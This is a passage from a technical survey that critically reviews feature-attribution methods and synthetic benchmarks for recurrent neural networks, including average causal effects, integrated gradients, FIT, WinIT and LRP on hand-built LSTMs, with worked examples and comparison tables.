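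Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied the algorithm to an LSTM that predicted an aircraft's trajectory from NASA flight data, with a lag of about 20 seconds. For a landing on a slippery runway, they examined the aircraft's lateral acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. The causal map showed strong effects from acceleration, pitch and roll up to 7 seconds earlier. They say this agrees with the flight data recorder report. The agreement makes the map plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to the LSTM, because the report describes only the landing.

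### What the product example shows

Chattopadhyay and colleagues motivate the ACE with the product $F(a, b) = ab$, where integrated gradients gives $a = 3$ a much higher score when $b$ is 100 than when it is 5. With their baseline of $(2, 2)$, that score is $(a - 2)(b + 2)/2$, the change in $a$ times the average of $b$ along the path. The ACE is instead

$$\mathrm{ACE}_a(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}[b]\,(\alpha - m)$$

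where $m$ is the midpoint of $a$'s range. If $a$ ranges from 0 to 4 and $b$ averages 50, then $a = 3$ gets a score of 50, whatever $b$ is in the case at hand.

A score that ignores $b = 100$ suits a question about what $a = 3$ does across the data, but it is not obviously an improvement for explaining why the input $(3, 100)$ produced an output of 300.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also argue that the entire change in output comes from $b$. That is true of the step from $(3, 5)$ to $(3, 100)$, because $a$ stays the same. Integrated gradients gives the same result if $(3, 5)$ is the baseline, attributing 0 to $a$ and 285 to $b$. Their objection comes from comparing two explanations that both use $(2, 2)$ as the baseline.

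The same example shows a weakness of the ACE. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that for a product of two functions, partial dependence recovers each function up to a constant factor. For $ab$, that factor is the mean of the other input, so if $b$ averages zero, the ACE of $a$ is zero at every value, even though $a$ affects the output.

### Parity

Suppose a network reads $n$ random bits, with $n$ at least 2, and outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. A recurrent network can do this with one bit of memory that flips whenever it reads a 1. Setting any single bit leaves at least one other random bit, so the total is still equally likely to be odd or even:

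$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = 0)] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = 1)] = \frac{1}{2}$$

The baseline is also 1/2, so every bit has an ACE of exactly zero, even though flipping any one bit changes the output for every possible sequence. Intervening on several bits together also gives an ACE of zero unless the intervention fixes all of them, because one free bit is enough to keep the average output at 1/2.

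Averaging causes this failure because changing a bit from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 in half of all sequences and lowers it by 1 in the rest, so the effects cancel. Averaging the absolute value of each change would give 1 for every bit.

*Contrastive ACE* (2021) uses the average causal effect (ACE) to help models generalise to new kinds of data. It calls the measure unbiased and criticises methods based on individual effects for not considering interactions. With parity, however, the individual effects show how strongly the output depends on each bit, and the ACE does not show this dependence at all.

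An ACE of zero for the third element of the 2019 task therefore doesn't show by itself that the GRU ignored it. Replacing the third element with noise changed none of the network's predictions for a million test sequences, which is better evidence.

The counts for the other two elements match their order in the integrated gradients map. Replacing the first element changed 1,956 predictions and replacing the second changed only 9, although the second has the higher causal score. These counts weaken the slight support that the average errors gave to the causal map.

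Nine changed predictions in a million can raise the share of wrong answers by at most 0.000009, but the reported error rose by 0.00013. If both figures come from the same sequences, "average test error" must mean something else, such as the average distance between output and label.

### The shortcut on the three-element task

The shortcut can be checked on a function that solves the three-element task. Remove the noise, so that the informative elements are all $+1$ or all $-1$ with equal chance, and let the network compute

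$$F = \sigma\left(k\,(x^{(0)} + x^{(1)} + x^{(2)})\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $k$ sets how sharply the output switches between the classes. The figures below are a hand calculation from the formulas above, not published results. They give the effect of setting $x^{(0)}$ to 1.

By symmetry, the baseline is 0.5 for both the exact average and the estimate. The exact average covers only two cases, because $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ are either both $+1$ or both $-1$. For the estimate, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 1, so the expansion point is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the correction is $2k^2\sigma''(k)$.

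| | $k = 1$ | $k = 4$ | $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output if the other two are $+1$ | 0.953 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Output if the other two are $-1$ | 0.269 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| **Exact effect** | +0.111 | +0.009 | +0.00002 |
| Output at the expansion point | 0.731 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Second-order correction | −0.182 | −0.545 | −0.009 |
| **Estimated effect** | +0.049 | −0.063 | +0.491 |

With $k = 1$, the estimate is less than half the true effect. With $k = 4$, it has the wrong sign. With $k = 10$, it is close to the largest possible effect, although the true effect is almost zero.

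The cause is the expansion point, which lies midway between the classes, where $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ are both 0, and no sequence has those values. The shortcut extrapolates the curvature at that point out to $+1$ and $-1$, where a steep sigmoid has already flattened. Adding the task's noise back hardly helps, because the data still form two separate clusters with their overall mean in the gap. Expanding around each class's mean and averaging the two results would be exact in this example.

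At $k = 4$, the exact effect of $x^{(0)}$ is only 0.009, although it counts as much toward the class as either of the other two elements. Those two always agree and together outweigh it, so setting it to 1 seldom matters. If they were independent of each other, they would disagree half the time and $x^{(0)}$ would decide the class, raising its effect to 0.246. The ACE therefore depends on correlations among the other elements as well as on the network. Integrated gradients, with zeros as the baseline, gives each element about 0.167 for a sequence of class 1.

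The GRU of Chattopadhyay and colleagues computes a different function, so the size of the error in their scores is unknown. But its informative input elements also average zero across the two classes, so the shortcut would start from a similar point. Directly averaging a few thousand runs would show whether 0.48 and 0.72 are right.

### Estimating effects without intervening

In 2020, Khademi and Honavar reused the simulated data to test a different way of estimating average effects. They wanted a method that needs no access to a model's internals, so they treated the model's inputs and outputs as observational data. They took each feature in turn as the "treatment", weighted the sequences to try to remove its association with the other features, and then estimated its effect on the predicted class.

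Khademi and Honavar generated 1,000 sequences of twelve elements and applied six weighting methods. All six gave significant effects for the first three features, with $p < 0.01$ each time. They report that only these three affected the output, but in their table four of the six methods also give the twelfth feature, which is pure noise, an effect of $-0.19$ with $p = 0.04$, below their threshold of 0.05. This could easily be chance, because nine independent tests of irrelevant features at that threshold would produce at least one false positive 37% of the time.

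Khademi and Honavar present their findings as agreeing with the 2019 results, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues had concluded that the network ignored the third element. The networks may have differed, since Khademi and Honavar describe theirs as the "3-layer neural network" from the 2019 experiments, while the 2019 paper reports a GRU for this task.

The method could also find an effect for the third element in a network that ignores it. To separate its effect from those of the first two, an estimator needs sequences in which the third element points to a different class than the first two, and the generator almost never produces any. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) calls this requirement positivity and defines it as every value of a feature having nonzero probability given the values of the others. Normal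 distributions satisfy this in theory, but weighting can't make up for cases missing from a sample of 1,000.

Khademi and Honavar advise trusting an effect when the different methods largely agree, but on this task all six would miss the same thing. Khademi and Honavar also assume that the user can submit any input to the model and observe its output, so the user could change the third element and see how the output changes.

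### Later work and indirect effects

Kancheti and colleagues train networks so that features have the effects experts specify, such as a steady rise in the output or no effect. They then use the 2019 estimator to check the result, so any error in the estimator's shortcut carries over into the check.

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, sped up the calculation. For recurrent networks that detected anomalies in simulated flights, the original formula took 65 to 176 minutes, and their fastest version took 3 minutes or less. It stores statistics in advance and replaces the matrix of second derivatives with a product of first derivatives. With this replacement, the correction can never be negative, but its correct value in the sigmoid example with $k = 4$ is $-0.545$.

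Both groups also address a limitation of the original definition, which assumes that inputs do not cause one another. Kancheti and colleagues give the example of predicting body mass index from a person's habits. Owning a dog may lower it by making the owner walk more, which is an indirect effect. The direct effect is any effect that remains when the amount of walking is held fixed. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows that ordinary partial dependence plots display direct effects and introduces other plots for the total effect of an intervention.

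Reddy and colleagues point out that an ordinary network has no connections from one input feature to another, so its indirect effects are always zero. They add such connections, following a known causal graph, and train them with the rest of the network. To measure a feature's direct effect, they change it and hold the features it influences at their baseline values. To measure its indirect effect, they leave it at its baseline and give those it influences the values they would have taken if it had changed.

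The total effect is described as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but this fails for products. Let $F(x, z) = xz$, where $x$ causes $z$ and $z = x$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. But the direct effect is zero because it changes $x$ while holding $z$ at 0, and the indirect effect is zero because it changes $z$ while holding $x$ at 0.

In a synthetic test with three variables, Reddy and colleagues compared the estimates from several methods with the true total effects. The average error was 0.11 for integrated gradients, 0.08 for the ACE and 0.06 for their own method. The clearest gain was for a variable that influenced the outcome only through the other two, where the error was 0.09 for the ACE and 0.04 for their method. On lung cancer data, the ACE did slightly worse than integrated gradients (0.78 against 0.72).

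In these comparisons, scores do better when they match the causal structure of the data. An ordinary network might ignore a variable that has a large indirect effect in the world, and a score faithful to the network would then be zero for that variable. In the three-element task, no element causes another, so each element's direct and total effects are the same.

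## Synthetic sequence benchmarks for trained recurrent networks

The three-element task has one number per time step, and its informative elements always come first. Larger benchmarks place the signal among many features, move it between features, delay its effect, or specify the size of each contribution as well as its location. An attribution method can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another, because each task exposes errors that the others cannot. All of them use trained networks, so a mismatch between the attribution map and the ground-truth mask may come from the network rather than the attribution method.

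### Blocks of signal in noise

A network that classifies brain scans reads a grid of numbers, with a row for each brain region and a column for each time step. A good map of that grid shows which regions mattered and when. To test whether saliency maps can do this, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, generated artificial grids with 100 features and 100 time steps:

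1. Fill the grid with independent Gaussian noise of mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Choose the positive or the negative class.
3. Inside a box of chosen features and time steps, add 1 to every element for the positive class or subtract 1 for the negative class.

The mask marks the box. Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM and several variants and used the absolute gradient as the attribution score. They rated each attribution map by how much its values overlapped with the absolute input values, which tend to be larger inside the box.

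| Time steps in the box | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Accuracy with input-cell attention | Overlap with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The early box, which Ismail and colleagues use as their main illustration, is poor evidence against the maps. The LSTM's accuracy on it was 53.4%, close to chance for two classes. The LSTM had hardly learned the signal, so a faithful map would not show it either.

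The middle box is a fairer test. The steps before and after it contain only noise, so the LSTM's 98.6% accuracy must come from the box. Yet in Ismail and colleagues' example map, the saliency appears only in the last few steps. The overlap score of 0.000 alone wouldn't show where the saliency falls, because a map of very small gradients scores low wherever it peaks.

### Why early saliency vanishes

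Ismail and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule. The gradient for an element at step $t$ contains one factor for every later step:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x^{(t)}} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h^{(T)}} \left( \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \frac{\partial h^{(k)}}{\partial h^{(k-1)}} \right) \frac{\partial h^{(t)}}{\partial x^{(t)}}$$

They argue that for distant steps each factor reduces to about $o^{(k)} \odot (1 - \tanh^2 c^{(k)}) \odot f^{(k)}$. All three terms are at most 1, so the product shrinks as the sequence goes on.

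This overstates the decay. The cell state passes from one step to the next through the forget gate alone, so along that path the output gate and the slope of the tanh enter only once, at the end:

$$\frac{\partial h^{(T)}}{\partial c^{(t)}} \approx o^{(T)} \odot \left(1 - \tanh^2 c^{(T)}\right) \odot \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f^{(k)}$$

Thirty steps follow the middle box. About 4% of the gradient remains after these steps if the forget gate is 0.9, and about 74% if it is 0.99. How badly saliency vanishes therefore depends on the gates the network has learned, and an LSTM does not necessarily have the problem.

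Ismail and colleagues also tested real brain recordings in which a period of rest followed each task. Networks trained on the rest periods alone identified the task no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the elements in the top tenth of the LSTM's saliency map came from rest periods. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the elements ranked highest by a different network's map lowered it by 6%. The other network's gradients were therefore a better guide to what the LSTM used than the LSTM's own gradients.

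That other network had input-cell attention, the remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose. At each step, a small attention module computes weights for all the inputs so far, and the LSTM cell receives weighted sums of them in place of the current input:

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\right), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

Here $X_t$ holds the inputs up to step $t$, with one row per step, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights. The final step then connects directly to every earlier input, so the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole chain.

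Input-cell attention changes the network rather than the attribution method, so it can't help explain an existing LSTM. It also doesn't combine reliably with other designs. A second kind of attention, which weights the hidden states of all time steps, gave an overlap of 0.048 on both the early and the middle box. Adding input-cell attention raised the overlap to 0.124 on the early box but lowered it to 0.014 on the middle box.

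### Confusing time with features

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) extended the block design to 70 datasets, each with 50 features and 50 time steps. In some, the box of informative elements moves from one example to the next. In others, the informative elements form a thin strip, covering a few features for most of the sequence or most features for a few steps. In a third group, the class depends on the box's position, not on whether its values are raised or lowered. The background noise comes from seven processes, including smooth and periodic ones.

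They trained four networks: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a temporal convolutional network (which slides small filters along the sequence) and a Transformer (which uses attention to relate all time steps to one another). They kept only networks with accuracy above 95% and tested ten attribution methods, with randomly assigned scores as a control.

The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method did. For the LSTM, removing a method's highest-ranked elements did not clearly hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. Across the networks, most methods found the informative time steps but highlighted nearly every feature within them.

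To isolate this confusion, Ismail and colleagues used 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The attribution maps were clear for a convolutional network that received each digit as an image, and for a temporal network that received the pixels as one feature over 784 steps. The maps became hard to interpret when the input was arranged as two features over 392 steps or 28 features over 28 steps. They leave the exact mechanism as an open question.

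For recurrent networks, the gradient formula gives part of the answer. In a simple recurrent network,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x^{(t)}} = W^\top \delta^{(t)}$$

where $\delta^{(t)}$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the total input of each hidden unit at step $t$. The weights $W$ are the same at every step. With one hidden unit, $\delta^{(t)}$ is a single number, so every column of the map has the same pattern of features and only its strength changes. A noise feature with a non-zero weight lights up whenever the informative features do. More hidden units allow the pattern to vary, but it always combines the same few sets of weights.

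In such a case, the map may describe the network correctly. A non-zero gradient means the output responds to the noise feature, and a network with 95% accuracy can still depend somewhat on noise.

The opposite mismatch is just as likely. In the standard box, more than 35% of the 2,500 elements are informative. If the noise is independent, adding up any ten informative elements would give the wrong class only about 8 times in 10,000. A network can therefore ignore most of the box and still classify almost perfectly, and a faithful attribution map of that network would miss most of the mask.

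### Two-step temporal rescaling

Ismail and colleagues tried to repair the maps by scoring time and features separately. Their temporal saliency rescaling works on top of any attribution method $R$:

1. Compute the ordinary map $R(X)$.
2. For each time step $t$, set all features at that step to zero, giving $\bar X$, and compute the map again. The time score is the total change in the map, $\Delta_t = \sum |R(X) - R(\bar X)|$.
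3. At each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one feature at a time to zero and measure the change in the map in the same way. This gives the feature scores. At all other steps they are zero.
4. Multiply the time score by the feature score.

The reported figures are for the temporal convolutional network. Rescaling raised the plain gradient's combined score for precision (how much of the saliency falls on informative elements) and recall (how many of those elements it covers) from 0.331 to 0.399 on the middle box and from 0.225 to 0.335 on the moving box. The results shown for the LSTM are example maps, which look clearer after rescaling.

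These scores measure changes in the map, which don't always match changes in the network's output. A linear network has the same gradient for every input, so masking never changes its gradient map. Rescaling would therefore give every feature a score of zero, however large its weight. Starting from gradient times input would avoid this.

The full procedure also takes a lot of computation. On a grid of 50 by 50, it can need 2,550 additional maps. Ismail and colleagues offer a faster version that masks each time step once and each feature once, for 100 maps in all. But this version multiplies one time profile by one feature profile, so it can only describe a rectangular pattern. If feature 1 matters early and feature 2 matters late, the product highlights both features at both times, an error that a benchmark with a single box of important features would not reveal.

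Recent benchmarks still plant signals in noise. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) inserts a distinctive segment into a 150-step series. The segment covers 20% to 40% of the series and is placed at random so that its position alone doesn't reveal the class. The paper tests gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, but on two convolutional networks rather than recurrent ones. *TimeSliver* (2026) uses newer synthetic tasks whose masks mark the salient time points but not the salient features, so they cannot show whether a method confuses the two.

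Differences like these make results hard to compare. Baer (2026) observes in *xaitimesynth* that each study currently rebuilds this kind of data from scratch. The paper offers a software package that adds a localised signal to a background series and saves the signal's position as the mask.

### When the relevant feature changes

In the tasks of Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, the relevant feature changes within a sequence, and the network makes a prediction at every step. Their State data have three features and a hidden state $s_t$ that is 0 or 1. With the features numbered from 0, the state determines their means:

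$$\mu_0 = (0.1,\; 1.6,\; 0.5), \qquad \mu_1 = (-0.1,\; -0.4,\; -1.5)$$

Each feature has a variance of 0.8. The state also decides which feature sets the probability that the label is 1:

$$p_t = \begin{cases} \sigma(x_{1,t}) & \text{if } s_t = 0 \\ \sigma(x_{2,t}) & \text{if } s_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

The Switch-Feature data have three states, each with its own relevant feature, and the features vary smoothly over time. Each state persists from one step to the next with probability 0.95, so it lasts about 20 steps on average.

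These tasks can expose maps that fail to follow the switch. The fast version of temporal rescaling would fail here because its maps are products. The average causal effect would also fail because it averages over the rest of the sequence.

State is a weaker test of memory than it appears. Under the printed transition probabilities, state 1 has a 90% chance of coming next whatever the current state, so each state would be drawn independently of the last. Tonekaboni and colleagues say in their main text that the probabilities change over time, so their program may not use the printed values. Either way, the two states' means are so far apart that a single observation would identify the state about 94% of the time, even if both states were equally common. A network could therefore do well while remembering very little.

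### Scoring changes in the prediction

Tonekaboni and colleagues designed their method, Feature Importance in Time (FIT), to find the observation that made a prediction change. For a set of features $S$ at step $t$, the score is

$$I(x_{S,t}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The first term is the change in the prediction between step $t-1$ and step $t$. The second is the part of that change left unexplained when only the features in $S$ are known at step $t$.

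To compute the second term, Tonekaboni and colleagues train a separate recurrent network to generate plausible values for the other features, given the past and the known features. They run the model being explained on several of these samples and average its predictions.

If the predicted probability of class 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first term is 1.76. If feature 1 alone would bring the prediction to 0.8, the second term is 0.04 and the feature scores 1.72. A feature that alone would leave the prediction at 0.1 scores zero. If the prediction instead stays at 0.9 from one step to the next, the first term is zero, so no feature can get a positive score, even if the prediction would fall sharply without it.

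The mask of Tonekaboni and colleagues suits this score because it marks the relevant feature only at the moment the state changes. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a map ranks marked elements above unmarked ones. On State, FIT reached 0.171 on this measure, and the next best method, integrated gradients, reached 0.041. On Switch-Feature, FIT reached 0.159 and the runner-up reached 0.048.

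FIT's performance depends heavily on its generator of plausible values. When Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced the generator with one that repeated the previous observation, the area fell from 0.15 to 0.03.

More recent work uses the same two datasets with a different mask. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, follow a convention that marks the relevant feature at every step. They trained a one-layer GRU on 800 sequences and tested it on 200. The ranking of methods on State turned upside down:

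| Method | Mask at state changes (2020) | Mask at every step (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.171 | 0.483 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.038 | 0.926 |
| LIME | 0.027 | 0.944 |
| Occlusion with values from other sequences | 0.025 | 0.809 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.024 | 0.857 |
| Occlusion with random values | 0.023 | 0.882 |

The 2025 column shows the area under a precision curve, so only the order of the methods can be compared between columns. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced DeepLIFT to deal with saturation. LIME fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near the input, and Gradient SHAP averages gradients at noisy points between a baseline and the input.

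FIT ranked first under one mask and last under the other. The labels are generated so that the current state's feature sets the label probability at every step, so the mask that marks this feature at every step is closer to what a model needs to solve the task well. The mask that marks only state changes suits someone who wants to know why a patient's predicted risk has just risen. A clinician might want either answer, but benchmark designers have to specify which one they are testing.

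### Current results on the switching tasks

Jang and colleagues also introduce TIMING, a new version of integrated gradients. The ordinary method with a zero baseline shrinks the whole sequence toward zero at once, which produces inputs unlike the training data and doesn't test the effect of losing only part of the sequence. TIMING holds randomly chosen segments at their original values while it shrinks the rest, then averages over many choices of segment. Unlike the ordinary method's scores, TIMING's scores don't have to sum to the change in output.

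On Switch-Feature, the improvement is small. TIMING had a precision score of 0.926, against 0.918 for ordinary integrated gradients, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.019. Jang and colleagues put more weight on a second measure, for which they remove the highest-scoring elements one by one and add up the changes in the output. TIMING also did better on that measure, scoring 0.208 against 0.196.

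Extrmask and ContraLSP, which both learn a mask by optimisation, matched the ground-truth mask best, with precision scores of 0.978 and 0.970. But removing the elements they ranked highest changed the output less (0.174 and 0.158). Jang and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods favour recovering the planted pattern over explaining the network.

Extrmask did well on Switch-Feature, with a recall score of 0.745, but its recall score on State was 0.012. Dynamask, an earlier method that also learns a mask, had a precision score of 0.335 on State. Random scores would have about the same precision, because the ground-truth mask marks one feature in three at every step.

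### Delayed effects

In the State and Switch-Feature tasks, an observation affects the label at its own time step. In many real sequences, the effect comes later. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2023) introduces a task to test this case. The task adapts the Spike data of Tonekaboni and colleagues, which have three fluctuating series with occasional spikes. In the original version, the label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in the first series and stays at 1. In the delayed version, the label changes two steps after that spike. The mask marks only that spike in both versions.

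Leung and colleagues trained a one-layer GRU with 200 hidden units and measured the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Method | Spike | Delayed spike |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |
| Occlusion with values from other sequences | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |

FIT failed even when the prediction lagged the spike by only two steps. The prediction has not yet changed when the spike occurs, so the spike cannot get a positive score. When the prediction does change, FIT scores only the observations at that later step. The spike ranked 168th on average. If the sequences have 80 steps, as in the original data, there are 240 observations to rank, so FIT did worse than random ordering.

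Occlusion probably performed so poorly because of how it was implemented. Replacing the spike would clearly change the prediction two steps later, but not the prediction at the same step.

WinIT, the method of Leung and colleagues, searches a window of later predictions. Let $i(S)_a^b$ be the change in the prediction at step $b$ when generated values replace the features $S$ from step $a$ through step $b$. The importance of the observation at step $a$ for the prediction at a later step $b$ is

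$$I(S, a, b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

Suppose the spike is at step 10 and the label changes at step 12. Replacing steps 10 to 12 removes the spike and changes the prediction, while replacing only steps 11 and 12 does neither. Step 10 gets a high score because this difference is large. Step 9 gets a low score because the spike is removed whether the replacement starts at step 9 or step 10. WinIT averages these differences over the window.

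This subtraction also accounts for neighbouring values that carry the same information. If WinIT replaced only one reading of a slowly changing temperature, the network could recover it from the next, so WinIT replaces the later readings too.

The window has to be long enough to cover the delay. Accuracy improved sharply until the window covered three predictions, the minimum for a delay of two steps, and then levelled off. Leung and colleagues knew the delay in their experiment, but a user with real data would have to guess it. Leung and colleagues name automatic selection of the window as a goal for future work.

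Integrated gradients did poorly on both versions because it also highlighted later spikes in the first series. These spikes don't affect the label, which is already 1. They might still make the GRU's predictions more confident, in which case integrated gradients would be describing the network correctly.

Results on the original Spike task also differ widely between the two studies. Occlusion with random values scored 0.894 in the study by Tonekaboni and colleagues and 0.187 in the one by Leung and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 0.332 over five training runs. DeepLIFT scored 0.520 in the first study and 0.887 in the second. Both studies generated the data the same way, so the differences must come from the trained networks or software details. Because scores can vary this much, a ranking based on one trained network is unreliable.

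### Arithmetic with known contributions

A mask records where the informative elements are but not how much each contributes, or in which direction. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, used arithmetic to fill this gap. Their networks read a sequence of number pairs and add or subtract two of the numbers. The two that count, $n_a$ and $n_b$, are in the upper row, and irrelevant numbers fill the lower row at all other steps:

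$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & n_a & 0 & 0 & n_b & 0 \\ n_1 & n_2 & 0 & n_4 & n_5 & 0 & n_7 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the subtraction $n_a - n_b$ with $n_a = 0.7$ and $n_b = 0.9$, the correct scores are $0.7$ and $-0.9$, and all other steps should get zero. A map that gave both steps the same positive score would match a mask perfectly but fail this test.

Arras and colleagues trained 50 single-cell LSTMs for each task. The training sequences had 4 to 10 steps and the test sequences 13 or 14. All the networks were very accurate, with a mean squared error below 0.0001. The table shows average correlations between the scores and the numbers. For a perfect method, the correlations would be 1 for both numbers on addition, and 1 for the first number and $-1$ for the second on subtraction.

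| Method | Addition: $n_a$, $n_b$ | Subtraction: $n_a$, $n_b$ | Share of scores on the two right steps, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, −0.99 | 98% |
| LRP, nothing to gates | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.99 | 99% |
| Occlusion | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | −0.26, −0.50 | 49% |
| LRP, proportional share to gates | 0.01, 0.10 | 0.03, −0.08 | 15% |

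Contextual decomposition splits an LSTM's internal signals into a part that comes from a chosen input and a part that comes from everything else. It works perfectly on addition but fails on subtraction. An LSTM can add numbers by accumulating them, since their order doesn't matter, but to subtract it needs its gates to keep track of which number came first. Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates saturate, which would make the linear approximations in contextual decomposition inaccurate.

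They say occlusion failed because the networks had always seen two relevant numbers in training and became unreliable when one was missing. That can't be the whole explanation, because only a quarter of the scores fell on the two relevant steps, so zeroing the irrelevant numbers must also have changed the output. Every step in the training data contains one number of size 0.5 or more, and occlusion replaces it with a pair of zeros that the network has never seen. The occlusion scores may accurately describe how the LSTM reacts to such a step, but they don't describe how it subtracts.

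The test was easier for gradient times input. A smooth network that computes $n_a - n_b$ accurately over a range of values must have a slope close to 1 for $n_a$, close to $-1$ for $n_b$ and close to zero for the irrelevant numbers. Multiplying these slopes by the inputs therefore gives the correct attributions without any off-distribution inputs. The same may not hold for a classifier, because its output can be flat where its confidence is highest.

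Arras and colleagues present the arithmetic tasks as a necessary but not sufficient test, and their second experiment supports this. They removed up to three words, highest-scoring first, from film reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly. On a scale where random removal counts as 0 and removal guided by a probability-based version of occlusion counts as 100, LRP reached 97, contextual decomposition 92 and gradient times input only 66. The scale favours occlusion, which itself works by removing words. Still, gradient times input did worse than contextual decomposition on the reviews, although it had passed the subtraction task that contextual decomposition failed.

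The version of LRP that assigns no relevance to gates clearly did best. Three others, which assign gates some relevance, failed even at addition. But the successful rule may have worked partly because the networks were tiny. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), a follow-up to this work, reports that the rule's results on the arithmetic tasks got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells. The suggested reason is that a larger LSTM may also use its gates to store the values of the input numbers, where the rule would miss them. Checking this in a trained LSTM would require finding out how that particular network divides the computation between its gates and its cells.

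## Recurrent networks with weights set by hand

To rule out the trained network as the source of a mismatch between an attribution map and the expected map, Hao set every weight of four LSTMs by hand in 2020. Anyone can therefore work out how each network reaches its answer, and all four solve their tasks perfectly. None of the five methods described in the introduction gave the expected map every time. Some mismatches are failures of the method, but others come from numerical settings or from an expected map that is open to dispute.

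### Counting with a single cell

The simplest network reads a string of the letters a and b and answers True if there are more as than bs. Each letter enters as a vector with a single 1, so a is $(1, 0)$ and b is $(0, 1)$. The network has one cell. Large constants hold all three gates open, at $\sigma(m)$ with $m = 50$, which a computer rounds to 1. The candidate value is

$$g^{(t)} = \tanh\left(u\,(x_a^{(t)} - x_b^{(t)})\right)$$

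With $u = 0.5$, every a adds $v = \tanh(0.5) \approx 0.46$ to the cell and every b subtracts the same amount. The score for True is the tanh of the final count, and the score for False is a constant of about 0.22.

For the string aaabb, the cell goes through the values 0.46, 0.92, 1.39, 0.92 and 0.46. The score for True is $\tanh(0.46) = 0.43$, so the network outputs True.

For occlusion, replacing one of the as with zeros brings the final count to 0, and the score for True falls from 0.43 to 0. Without one of the bs, the count is 0.92 and the score rises to 0.73. An a therefore scores 0.43 and a b scores $-0.30$. The gradient is the product of three slopes and is the same at every step:

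$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_a^{(t)}} = \left(1 - \tanh^2 0.46\right)\left(1 - \tanh^2 0.5\right) \times 0.5 = 0.32, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_b^{(t)}} = -0.32$$

| Method | Each a | Each b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, summed within the step | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| Occlusion | 0.43 | −0.30 |
| LRP | 0.43 | −0.43 |

Hao expected scores of about the same size for all letters, with opposite signs for a and b. The plain gradient fails only because the two entries within each step cancel when added. Their absolute values would add up to 0.64 for every letter. Occlusion's smaller score for b is also reasonable, because the tanh flattens as the count grows, so removing a b changes the output less than removing an a.

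LRP works on this string but fails on others. In aabbb, the count is back at zero after four letters. Because LRP passes relevance to earlier steps in proportion to the cell's value, the final b gets all the relevance and the first four letters get none, although removing any one of them would change the output.

To test how much this depends on the gates, Hao lowered $m$ so that they were no longer fully open and the count no longer returned exactly to zero. The test used 1,000 random strings, each with at least one prefix containing equal numbers of $a$s and $b$s.

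| $m$ | Accuracy | Strings in which LRP left the balanced prefix blank |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 100% | 22.0% |
| 9 | 100% | 69.9% |
| 12 | 100% | 99.8% |

The small constant $\varepsilon$ in the LRP rule accounts for much of this. If $c$ is what remains in the cell after the prefix, the letters before that point keep only the share $|c| / (|c| + \varepsilon)$ of the relevance they would otherwise get. Hao used $\varepsilon = 0.001$. With the average remainder, that share is about 90% at $m = 4$ but 0.3% at $m = 12$. The network needs only $m = 7$ to classify every test string correctly, so the 99.8% figure comes from gates much more extreme than the task requires.

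### One task, two networks

The subsequence task asks whether a string of the letters a to d contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with any number of other letters in between. Hao built two LSTMs for it that give the same answer for every string but compute it differently.

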